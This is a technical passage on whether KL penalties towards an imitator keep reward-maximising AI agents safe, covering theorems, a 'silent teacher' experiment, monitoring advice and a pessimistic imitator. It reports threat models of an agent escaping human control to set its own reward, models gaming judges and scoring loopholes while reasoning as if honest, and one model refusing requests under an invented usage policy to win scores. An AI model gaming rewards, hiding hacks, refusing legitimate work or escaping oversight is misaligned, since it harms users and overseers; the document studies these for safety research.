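If an agent has a lifetime budget for diverging from the imitator, it uses none of that budget while it behaves exactly like the imitator. It can do this for years, then use the whole budget when something unprecedented happens. The agent loses some reward by waiting, so the strategy suits tasks that don't require urgent action.

Departing from the imitator incurs a larger penalty in a familiar situation. If the owner has already handled a yen invoice in the usual way, any twin that had yen as its trigger has predicted wrongly and lost its weight. The data haven't yet tested the twins in new situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) addresses the same danger by making an agent averse to novel schemes once it has become used to high rewards.

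More training data rules out more triggers, but it does little to make a larger KL budget safe. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest unprecedented event of someone's last month with the simplest one of their second month of life. The recent one takes only slightly longer to describe. Proposition 2 makes this precise by showing that, as time passes, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. It eventually falls below even the logarithm of the logarithm of the elapsed time.

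The proof uses events of the form "this is step *T*", which always happen for the first time at step *T*. Some very large numbers, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, have very short descriptions, so however much time has passed, some later step has a description that is short for its size. A theorem that Zvonkin and Levin published in 1970 shows how quickly the shortest description of any later step lengthens over time.

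That later step might lie far beyond the lifetime of any real agent, but the same argument works on a practical scale with powers of two. The next step whose number is a power of two always arrives before the agent's history has doubled in length, and describing step 2ⁿ takes roughly log₂ *n* bits plus a small overhead. Between step one million and step one trillion, *n* rises from 20 to 40, so a million times more data would raise this part of the agent's penalty by only about one bit, or 0.7 nats.

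Better imitation scores wouldn't reveal the problem either. If the owner were still in charge when the first yen invoice arrived, giving the twins a one-in-a-million share would add about a millionth of a nat to the imitator's loss. The imitator would then discard those twins, but others with different triggers would remain.

Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. They conclude that designers who want a base policy for a goal-directed agent should not try to approximate ideal Bayesian imitation, and they propose the pessimistic imitator instead.

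### How large the price might be

Twenty bits is only an illustration, and the true figure could be much higher. Cohen and colleagues call *d* a small constant, covering the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. In an ordinary programming language, that code might take 200 bytes, which is 1,600 bits or about 1,100 nats, before counting the other terms. A lifetime budget of 10 nats would then guarantee the switch in only about 1% of lifetimes. But if a developer allows 0.04 nats per token with no limit on the total, the allowance reaches 1,100 nats after about 28,000 tokens. The theorem is therefore most worrying for agents that run for a long time on an allowance that keeps growing.

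The constant also depends on what the programming language already contains. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, define a version of Solomonoff induction in which programs can look up everything the learner already has access to. A program that can call an installed software library doesn't need to include the library's code. Likewise, if an imitator already has access to planning software, the twins could be short, because each could refer to the planner in a few bits.

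The term *K*(*v*ξ(*h*)) is harder to interpret. The planner inside a twin needs a stopping point for its search, and it can only compute reward estimates scaled by ξ(*h*), the probability of the history, so its stopping point is the product *v*ξ(*h*). This number is tiny for a long and unpredictable history, and writing out all its digits could take a very long program. If the twins had to include those digits, the bound could be too large to be useful.

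Cohen and colleagues reply that *v* is free to vary, so one can choose a target that makes the product simple by giving up some reward. A rough calculation suggests that this works well. Rounding the product down to 11 significant binary digits lowers the target by at most 0.1%, and the digits take about 10 bits to record. The twin must also include the product's order of magnitude. If the history contains a million bits of surprise, the product is around 2 to the power of minus one million, and recording the exponent takes about 20 bits plus some overhead. The whole term is then perhaps 30 or 40 bits, or 20 to 30 nats.

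This estimate weakens Cohen and colleagues' claim that, as the training data grow, the only change is that unprecedented events become more complex. The exponent can also take more bits to record as the history grows. A million times more surprise could add about 20 bits, or 14 nats. More data may therefore help more than Proposition 2 suggests, but the benefit would still grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

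### From a permitted policy to a harmful one

Theorem 1 proves that a policy with near-maximal reward exists within the budget, but not that the policy is harmful or that training would find it. The case for harm depends on further assumptions. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that acts in the real world and receives its reward through its observations. They assume that the agent can secure near-maximal reward permanently only by escaping human control and setting its own reward, and that it is clever enough to recognise this.

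Under those assumptions, the existence of the theorem's policy is enough to show that a perfect optimiser would be unsafe. The best policy within the budget must earn at least as much as that one, and every policy that earns that much is unsafe. A weaker optimiser might never find such a policy. If honest work can earn nearly as much as any other strategy, the theorem gives no reason to expect harm, because the planner inside the twins might choose honest work.

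On the web forum LessWrong, one reader of the paper by Cohen and colleagues doubted that imitation is the weak point. If an agent can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, the reader argued, it can probably extrapolate normal behaviour there too. Another replied that reward can be extrapolated further than behaviour. For example, people would gladly reward an agent for curing malaria, even if some of the steps made no sense as things they might do themselves.

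The sceptic has a point, because Theorem 1 measures reward by the agent's own predictions. In a situation so strange that the agent can't tell what earns reward, *V*\* may be low. But an agent that is unsure about reward can still choose the action with the highest expected reward, and uncertainty about the demonstrator gives it more actions to choose from.

A third reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. The reader suggested checking whether a high-level summary of the agent's output also looks normal, since strange behaviour that incurs little penalty token by token may look strange in summary. A KL penalty towards the true trusted policy ought to provide this check automatically. It is an open question whether an imitator would assign strange summaries a low enough probability.

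### Idealised induction as a guide to real networks

Cohen and colleagues say the main limitation of their negative results is that they rely on Solomonoff induction, an unrealistic algorithm. But they argue that if something goes wrong even for an ideally careful and open-minded reasoner, people should be wary of it happening in real systems as those become more careful and open-minded. They also cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate a preference for short programs.

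Ebtekar and colleagues, including Marcus Hutter, who co-authored the theorem, defend that preference in more detail. They begin with the problem that data alone give no reason to prefer one prediction over another. Suppose a function takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 and returns whole numbers in the same range, including 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would guess that it returns 0 for 0, but 19¹⁶ functions fit the three observations, and equally many of them return each possible answer for 0. One of them, a cubic polynomial (with arithmetic modulo 19), returns 9. Past experience with other functions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to choosing which experience to rely on.

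Any learner that predicts better than chance must therefore start with a preference that the data didn't supply. Ebtekar and colleagues favour short programs that can use everything the learner already has. They proved that a rival method can predict substantially better only if its code already contains extra information about the data. The starting preference matters for the twins because only the prior can separate a model from its twin before *E* happens. A prior that strongly favours models in which people carry on as before would shrink the twins' share, whereas Solomonoff's prior penalises them only for their extra length.

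The evidence that real networks share the preference for short programs is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionate share of parameter settings compute functions that much narrower networks could also compute. A network with random settings that fits the data is therefore likely to compute a fairly simple function. They also cite work in which researchers trained a network to approximate Solomonoff induction on the output of random programs. But narrow networks are not quite the same as short programs, and Ebtekar and colleagues leave open whether the preference extends to all short programs and what it means for practical training methods.

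Sterkenburg is sceptical of the comparison. For any prediction method that runs on a real computer, one can choose a programming language and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction, so calling a network an approximation gives almost no information about its predictions. Solomonoff induction is attractive because it eventually predicts every computable pattern, and any such approximation loses this property. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also generate a sequence that the predictor will never learn, by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor assigns no higher probability than the alternative.

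The choice of programming language matters even for the ideal version. Changing the language alters the general bounds only by a constant, but Sterkenburg notes that a particular sequence's probabilities under two languages can differ by any factor. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that an unlucky choice can make AIXI, an ideal agent that plans using Solomonoff induction, misbehave drastically. The constant *d* in Theorem 1 also depends on this choice and could be enormous in a sufficiently awkward language.

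These criticisms weaken the claim that networks inherit the theorem because they approximate Solomonoff induction. They weaken the twin argument less, because it doesn't rely on Solomonoff induction being the best way to learn. It requires only that the imitator give a non-negligible probability to people who behave normally until something new happens and then do something simple. An imitator with three candidate models of the firm's owner may give such twins no probability, but a large network that has learned from the writing of millions of people, including many who changed their behaviour suddenly, may give them more than enough.

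Running time is a more serious obstacle to applying the proof directly. Description length doesn't include it, so the planner inside a twin can be a short program that takes longer than the age of the universe to finish. A real network has to produce each token with limited computation, so it can't contain such a planner. Ebtekar and colleagues don't analyse the trade-off between data and computing time. But some behaviours that earn high reward, such as repeating one action or saying nothing, need no search once the agent has found them. A real imitator can easily represent those, and the reinforcement learner can do the searching during training.

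## Checking for the failure in a trained language model

Theorem 1 concerns an imitator that nobody can run, so Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real one has a similar weakness. They trained an agent under a hard KL budget, with an ordinary language model as its base policy.

### A teacher rewarded for a cheerful student

The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model from Mistral AI, writes the student's lines, and its predictions of what the teacher would write next serve as the base policy. Cohen and colleagues used a version trained only to predict text. This training has the same goal as Bayesian imitation, a low KL divergence from the source of the data to the model, though Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator.

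Each episode starts from a short opening transcript. The agent adds tokens until the label for the student's turn appears. Mixtral then writes the student's reply, stopping when it produces the label for the teacher's next turn. DistilBERT, a small model that classifies text as positive or negative, scores the reply between 0 and 1, and this score is the agent's reward. Rewards add up without any discount for later ones, and the episode ends when the transcript reaches 256 tokens. Few people would want a teacher to maximise a student's happiness, even though it is a plausible sign of good teaching.

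The agent uses a single trained layer to turn the activations of Mixtral's last three hidden layers, and the fraction of the episode remaining, into adjustments to Mixtral's token probabilities. The budgeting mechanism described earlier limits the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats per episode, and at the start of training it uses a sixteenth of the remaining budget on each token. Mixtral's sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is 1 for the base policy and 0.05 for the student, so the student is almost deterministic.

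Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy a little at a time. It ran for 6 million steps, with an update every 64 episodes. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million steps. A run of 9 million steps, which includes a later stage with longer episodes, took about 90 hours on two A100 GPUs. The code is public.

Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others. That is reasonable if the aim is to study well-optimised agents, but the remaining runs can't show how reliably training produces the behaviour.

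### The agents learned to say nothing

When the teacher's turn is empty, the student's reply tends to be empty too, and DistilBERT rates an empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. These rewards add up because empty exchanges are short, so many fit in an episode. If an exchange of real sentences takes 40 tokens and an empty one takes 8, an episode has room for about six real exchanges, worth at most 6 points in total, or 32 empty ones, worth 16. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more rewards.

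Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, when silence was still unlikely under Mixtral. After several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the agent could stay silent with almost no further divergence, like the planner in the proof of Theorem 1. The 10-nat agents used nearly their whole budget on the same switch, but they didn't have enough left for the change in spacing and kept the student silent only some of the time.

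Cohen and colleagues then doubled the episode length to 512 tokens, kept the total budget the same and trained for another 3 million steps. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with 10 nats and more frequent with 20, even though halving the average divergence per token might be expected to make the agents behave more normally. A budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens also produced more empty replies than 10 nats over 256, although both average about 0.04 nats per token.

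GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it preferred the agent named first, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat agent against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10-nat agent against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
| 20-nat agent against 10-nat agent | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

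More optimisation made the teacher worse and simpler. Judging by the interval widths, each comparison used about 300 pairs. The intervals account for random variation in which transcripts the judge saw, but three agents per budget are too few to estimate how much training runs differ.

### From 10 nats to one conversation in 22,000

If an agent always follows some pattern, its divergence from the base policy is at least ln(1/*p*), where *p* is the pattern's probability under the base policy. An agent limited to 10 nats can therefore always follow a pattern only if Mixtral, the base policy, would produce it in at least one of every 22,000 or so conversations (*e*¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations collected for training would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent is within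 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, because it has exploited Mixtral's overestimate of the probability of a simple behaviour.

This inference is plausible but loose. Nobody counted silent teachers in Mixtral's training data, and text from the web may include blank templates and broken transcripts that make empty turns more common than in real lessons. The figure of 22,000 also applies only to patterns that the 10-nat agents showed almost every time. If a pattern appeared in half of their episodes, Mixtral could give it a probability as low as one in 2 billion. For a pattern that the 20-nat agents always showed, the probability could be as low as one in 485 million.

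The experiment also leaves part of the theoretical argument untested. Theorem 1 relies on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it happens to suit this reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and their training process were too weak to show the theorised failure. They didn't vary how unfamiliar the situation was, so the experiment doesn't test the role of unprecedented events. They also couldn't try a pessimistic imitator as the base policy, because they had no practical way to approximate one.

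### Earlier work on overoptimisation

The silent teacher is an example of *overoptimisation*, in which utility falls as reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

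The gold score rose at first and later fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, they fitted these curves, where *a* and *c* are constants that depend on the proxy and the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N} = d\,(a - c\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - c\ln d)$$

For best-of-*N* sampling, they chose the formula using data up to about 6 nats and then tested it up to about 10.

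Adding a KL penalty in reinforcement learning had much the same effect as stopping training early. It limited how far the model moved along the curve but didn't measurably improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. They also noted that a small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, as later happened with the silent teacher.

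*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall from overoptimisation in methods that train a language model directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Models with smaller KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length. This is another reason to expect a tight budget to favour simple behaviour over good behaviour.

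More preference data makes the proxy more accurate, but it supports only a slightly larger budget. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied an idealised model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. After *M* comparisons and with a KL budget of *b* nats, the average improvement in true reward is at most

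$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{\,b,\ \ln(1+2pM)\,\}}$$

where *p* is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons spread over 1,000 prompts, and each response is relevant to only one prompt. The data then support a budget of about 6.4 nats. Collecting a thousand times more comparisons would add only 6.9 nats, and any budget beyond that gives the agent more room to exploit errors without raising the ceiling on true reward. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, the predicted pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation. These data concern the reward rather than the demonstrator, so the result is separate from the slow growth of the safe budget in Proposition 2, and a designer faces both limits.

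### Whether a KL penalty restrains newer models

The best recent evidence for the penalty is in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026). They trained small Qwen models on school mathematics problems, with another small language model judging the answers. Without a penalty, the models learned to fool the judge with stray brackets and invented formatting tags. The table shows the share of test problems the models solved correctly.

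| Training method | 1.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 0.5 billion parameters, model as judge | 0.5 billion parameters, answers checked by rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| No penalty | 1.9% | 20.7% | 52.1% |
| KL penalty | 55.5% | 24.2% | 44.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.8% | 41.0% | 56.2% |

The KL penalty prevented the failure in the larger model, though that comparison appears to rest on a single run of each method. It helped the smaller model only a little, and it reduced accuracy by 8 points when a rule checked the answers. Ackermann and colleagues got better results in all three settings by penalising large training gradients instead, which makes training less likely to settle on sharp peaks in the reward.

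Other experiments are less encouraging. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute trained four open models on programming tasks with loopholes in the scoring. The instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them. The researchers tried KL coefficients of 0, 0.005 and 0.02, and all four models learned to exploit the loopholes with most of these values.

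The penalty also made the cheating harder to see. With a high coefficient, the models more often reasoned as if they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted a hack. Golechha and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised the hack more fully. Another possible explanation is that ordinary reasoning incurs almost no KL penalty, so an agent can imitate it for hundreds of tokens and diverge only in the few that carry out the hack. Models trained without the penalty misbehaved more on unrelated tests, so the penalty may still have had some benefit.

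Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained language models against judges that had learned to reproduce the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every model ended up with high scores from its own judge and poor ones from gpt-oss-120b. Larger judges only delayed the problem, and a KL penalty did not prevent it either.

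The size of the coefficient may explain part of this. With a coefficient of β, an agent will accept up to 1/β nats of KL divergence for each extra point of reward. At β = 0.02 that is 50 nats, more than twice what the silent teacher needed. Common algorithms rescale rewards during training, so the effective limit varies, but coefficients this small leave plenty of room for a simple exploit. A larger coefficient would only partly solve the problem. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a KL limit reduces the damage a faulty reward can do but does not fix the reward.

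### Many developers now train without it

Published training methods no longer match Cohen and colleagues' statement that all cutting-edge language models are KL-regularised. According to Ackermann and colleagues, developers who train on tasks with automatically checkable answers have generally dropped the KL penalty. They give GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples, and say that Kimi's developers kept the penalty for stability. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a leading Chinese open model, describes keeping the penalty but varying its strength by subject, and says that a weak penalty or none can improve results in mathematics. None of these sources covers the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

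The coefficient varies just as much for agents that use tools over many turns. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it to zero, following other recent work. *Clearing the FoG* (2026), which trains agents to retrieve evidence from a database of linked facts, uses 0.03 and measures divergence from the model after supervised fine-tuning. *Frontier Learning* (2026), which trains reasoning models, uses zero for most runs and 0.0001 for its longest ones. At 0.0001, one point of reward could offset 10,000 nats of divergence, so the penalty can help stabilise training but offers almost no protection against a rare disaster.

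Developers' reasons for keeping or dropping the penalty often have little to do with safety. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because two GPUs didn't have enough memory for both the agent and the reference model. *APO* (2025) found that models learned reasoning tasks faster without it but did worse on general tests. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing the penalty made a standard algorithm collapse when rewards were sparse. But that penalty measured divergence from a recent snapshot of the agent, so it slows how quickly the agent changes but doesn't keep its behaviour close to that of anyone the designers trust.

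Even when a penalty refers to the right policy, it may not work as its formula suggests. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that one way of estimating KL divergence in the training loss introduces a systematic error into the model's updates and leads to worse results. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the same flaw and corrects it. Someone judging a system therefore needs to know which policy the penalty refers to and how the developers compute it, as well as its coefficient.

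### Signs to monitor

The most direct check is to estimate the *total* divergence by adding up the log ratios for every token in a conversation or task and averaging these totals over many episodes. Individual episodes with very high totals also deserve attention.

It also helps to plot the running total against the position in the episode. The silent teacher produced a steep rise followed by a nearly flat line. The flat part isn't reassuring, because by then the base policy is predicting the next token of a transcript that the agent has already changed. Comparing the later turns with conversations that the base policy wrote on its own can reveal a change that doesn't show up in the token-by-token figures.

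A sudden loss of variety is another warning sign. Outputs may become very short, repeat the same phrases or follow one template whatever the prompt. Compressing a batch of transcripts gives a rough measure of this, since repetitive text compresses well. In a course on training with human feedback, Lambert describes another recurring sign: the training reward keeps climbing while results on separate evaluations peak and then decline.

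Separate evaluations can fail too. Liu and colleagues trained models using judges that reasoned before scoring. One model, based on Llama-3.1-8B and trained without a KL penalty, earned high marks from both its own judge and gpt-oss-120b by refusing requests, inventing a usage policy that forbade them and then praising its own refusals. The same strategy beat a reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. The researchers recognised it only when they read the outputs, and all 100 that they inspected followed it.

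## Building an imitator that underestimates what the demonstrator would do

An imitator's errors are dangerous mainly when it overestimates how often the demonstrator would take some action, because a reward-maximising agent can exploit the error, as the silent teacher did. Underestimating only leaves the agent with less freedom than it could safely have had. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that, with high probability, errs only by underestimating. Cohen and colleagues later proposed it as the base policy for a reward-maximising agent, and it is the pessimistic imitator behind the rule "Don't do anything I might never do".

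### Ranking the models and taking the minimum

The pessimistic imitator starts from the same candidate models and prior weights as a Bayesian imitator. At every step it does the following:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. It ranks the models by their updated weights.
3. It works down the ranking and admits each model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. The admitted models are the top set.
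4. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives.
5. It acts according to these minimum probabilities. If they sum to less than 1, it uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator to choose.

In symbols, the pessimistic imitator ξ_α gives action *a* after history *h* the probability

$$\xi_\alpha(a\mid h) = \min_{\nu\,\in\,\text{top set}} \nu(a\mid h)$$

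and asks with probability θ(*h*), which is 1 minus the sum of these minimums. The minimums form a semi-distribution, and they fall short of 1 whenever the models in the top set disagree.

The restriction in the first step matters because the imitator's own actions are not evidence about the demonstrator. The Bayesian imitator in Theorem 1 did not have this restriction.

The threshold in the third step is relative, so the top set always contains at least one model, because the imitator compares the highest-ranked model's weight with a fraction of that same weight. A fixed cut-off of 1% would leave the set empty if a thousand models each had a weight of 0.1%. The relative threshold also limits the set to at most 1/α models, since the tenth model in a ranking, for instance, can't hold more than a tenth of the top ten's combined weight.

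### Three models of a machine operator

Suppose an imitator has watched someone operate a machine. At each step the operator can let the machine continue, stop it, or disable its alarm. Three candidate models remain, and the table shows their predictions for the next step and three ways of combining them.

| | Weight | Continue | Stop | Disable alarm | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
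| Model B | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | |
| Model C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | |
| Bayesian average | | 0.855 | 0.1175 | 0.0275 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.1 | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Pessimistic, α = 0.04 | | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The Bayesian average gives disabling the alarm a probability of 2.75%, nearly all of it from model C. An agent that disables the alarm with certainty therefore diverges from the Bayesian imitator by ln(1/0.0275), or 3.6 nats. A budget of 10 nats would allow this, even if the real operator would never touch the alarm.

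To build the top set, the imitator goes down the ranking and divides each model's weight by the total weight so far, including that model's. A's share is 100%, B's is 0.25/0.95, or 26%, and C's is 5%. At α = 0.1, the top set is A and B. The lowest probabilities these two models assign are 0.80 to continuing, 0.10 to stopping and 0 to disabling the alarm, which leaves a 10% chance of asking. Because the imitator gives disabling the alarm zero probability, no finite KL budget lets the agent do it.

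At α = 0.04, model C also enters the top set. C predicts that the operator will disable the alarm, but including C does not make that action more available, because A still gives it zero probability. Including C does remove the option of stopping, and the imitator now asks the operator half the time. The rule does not account for which actions are dangerous, so if an emergency required stopping the machine, an agent held to this imitator could not stop it unless the operator made the choice.

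A larger α means fewer questions, but it can exclude the true model from the top set. If C were the correct model, an imitator with α = 0.1 would assign a 10% probability to stopping the machine, even though the operator never stops it. An agent could then stop the machine with certainty while its KL divergence from the imitator was 2.3 nats. The protection depends on the true model being in the top set now and at every later step.

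### Why the true model stays in the top set

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that a true model with prior weight *w* stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*. They did this by tracking the inverse of the true model's current weight. This inverse grows when the evidence misleadingly counts against the true model.

Suppose B is the true model. Its weight is 0.25, so its inverse weight is 4. The imitator asks the operator to act, and one of three things happens:

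| Operator's action | Probability under B | B's new weight | New inverse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0.80 | 0.234 | 4.275 |
| Stop | 0.19 | 0.404 | 2.474 |
| Disable alarm | 0.01 | 0.091 | 11 |

The expected new inverse weight is 0.80 × 4.275 + 0.19 × 2.474 + 0.01 × 11, which is exactly 4 again. The same happens in general. Writing τ for the true model and ξ for the Bayesian average, Bayes' rule multiplies the true model's weight by τ(*a*)/ξ(*a*), and so multiplies the inverse weight by ξ(*a*)/τ(*a*). The expected value of that factor is

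$$\sum_a \tau(a)\,\frac{\xi(a)}{\tau(a)} = \sum_a \xi(a) = 1$$

If the true model gives some action zero probability, the sum leaves out that action and the expected factor is below 1. With A as the true model, for example, the inverse weight starts at 1.43 and its expected next value is 1.39. When the imitator acts by itself, the weights don't change.

A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a *martingale*, and one whose expected next value is never higher than its present value is a *supermartingale*. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that if such a quantity can't be negative and starts at *x*, the probability that it *ever* reaches a higher value *y* is at most *x*/*y*. Ville connected probability with betting, as *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains. If a sceptic bets against the true model at odds that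 are fair under that model, the sceptic's wealth rises and falls in proportion to the inverse weight. If the sceptic had more than an *x*/*y* chance of turning *x* pounds into *y* pounds, they could quit on reaching *y* and make an average profit from a fair game, which is impossible.

A model with a weight of at least α is always in the top set, because the running total never exceeds 1. The true model can therefore leave only if its inverse weight rises from 1/*w* to above 1/α, and the chance of that is at most (1/*w*)/(1/α), or α/*w*. If B is true and α is 0.001, the chance is at most 0.4%.

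This single guarantee covers the agent's whole lifetime. A separate guarantee at each step, with a 0.4% risk every time, would be of little use over a million steps. The guarantee also holds whichever candidate is true, not just on average over the prior, but it weakens quickly as the true model's weight shrinks. If C is true, α = 0.04 admits C at first but guarantees only a 20% chance that it stays. A 99% chance requires α = 0.0005. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below *w*, but the designers have to estimate *w* without knowing which model is true.

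*Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) uses the same martingale to estimate how many balls of each colour an urn contains while they are still being drawn. It keeps every hypothesis whose weight is still more than α times *its own prior weight*. This excludes the truth with probability at most α, whatever the prior, so nobody has to estimate *w*. The rule would work badly for the imitator, however, because of the twins from Theorem 1. Until its trigger occurs, a twin keeps the same fraction of its prior weight as the original model does, so the rule would keep the twin whenever it kept the original. Some twin would always predict a different action, so the minimum would always be zero and the imitator would never stop asking. The imitator can act only because it drops models for being complicated, and this makes it depend on *w*.

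A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing an early version of the imitator, suggested that many deceptive models could copy the true model until they had pushed it out of the top set, then all misbehave at once. The post's author replied that this won't happen if α is low enough. While a deceptive model copies the true one perfectly, the ratio of their weights stays fixed, so waiting doesn't help it. The true model's weight can fall only through bad luck in the demonstrator's actions, and the martingale limits how much bad luck there can be.

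### Why the minimum repairs the KL limit

While the true model is in the top set, its own prediction is among those that the imitator compares. The minimum therefore can't exceed the true probability of any action:

$$\xi_\alpha(a\mid h) \;\le\; \tau(a\mid h)$$

For any policy π, the log ratio of π to ξ_α is then at least as large as the log ratio of π to τ. Averaging over the agent's actions gives

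$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi_\alpha)$$

Every policy within a given budget of the pessimistic imitator is therefore within the same budget of the trusted policy. This result, the containment theorem (Theorem 4 in Cohen and colleagues' paper), holds for any budget, reward and length of time.

The next table applies it to the machine operator, with model A as the truth and α = 0.1. It shows the divergence in nats for a single step.

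| Agent's policy | From the Bayesian imitator | From the pessimistic imitator | From the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the operator exactly | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always continues | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Always stops | 2.14 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Always disables the alarm | 3.59 | infinite | infinite |

The pessimistic figure is never below the true one. The Bayesian figure is slightly too low for stopping and infinitely too low for disabling the alarm. A reward-maximising agent would look for that sort of gap.

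Taking the minimum also keeps the twins from raising any probability, because adding a model to a minimum can only lower the result. If the true demonstrator would never carry out the planner's scheme, the scheme has zero probability however many twins predict it.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that any useful policy fits within the budget. Even an agent that copies the operator exactly uses 0.11 nats at this step, which would exhaust a lifetime budget of 10 nats in about 94 similar steps. If the members of the top set disagree completely, every action has infinite divergence. An agent that uses this imitator therefore needs the option of not choosing.

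The imitator also has to exclude the agent's actions from its evidence. Cohen and colleagues write the posterior as a function of the whole history, without marking who chose each action, but they take the guarantee about the top set from the 2022 paper, which counts only the demonstrator's choices. The difference could be serious. Suppose A is true, α is 0.1 and the imitator learns from the agent's actions. Each time the agent stops the machine, the odds shift towards B by a factor of 1.9, because B gives stopping a higher probability than A does. After six stops, A drops out of the top set, leaving only B, since C gave stopping zero probability. The agent can then disable the alarm using 4.6 nats, because its own actions supplied the evidence for B.

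### How closely events follow the demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda studied whether an imitator running by itself, with no reward to maximise, would lead to much the same events as if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Earlier theory had answered this only for environments that restart, where a learner can average its mistakes over many attempts because, for example, it gets a new car after each crash. Cohen (2023) writes in *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had previously shown that an imitation learner exists for an environment that never resets.

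All of the results assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models, but their other assumptions vary. The first result, predictive convergence, requires α to be smaller than *w* and the true model to stay in the top set. Under these conditions, the gap between the imitator's own action probabilities and the demonstrator's shrinks over time, quickly enough that the cubes of the gaps have a finite expected sum. The environment can be random and can depend on the whole history.

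This follows from a bound on how often the imitator asks, because the gap equals the probability of asking. At α = 0.1, if A is true, the imitator underestimates the probability of continuing by 0.10 and gets the other two actions right, so the total gap is 0.10, which is also its probability of asking.

Both results rest on a theorem about ordinary prediction, in which the learner sees every outcome. The weighted average of the best few models converges on the truth. If the averages of the top five and the top four models both converge on the truth, the fifth model must too, provided it holds a reasonable share of the top five's weight. The relative threshold in the top set guarantees this share. In ordinary prediction, the squared errors have a finite expected sum. The imitator learns only when it asks, which adds a factor of the asking probability and turns the squares into cubes.

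Two further theorems assume that the environment and the demonstrator are *fair*, meaning that neither reacts to who chose an action. A client who resents automated replies would violate this assumption, as would a demonstrator who behaves differently after learning that the imitator chose the previous action.

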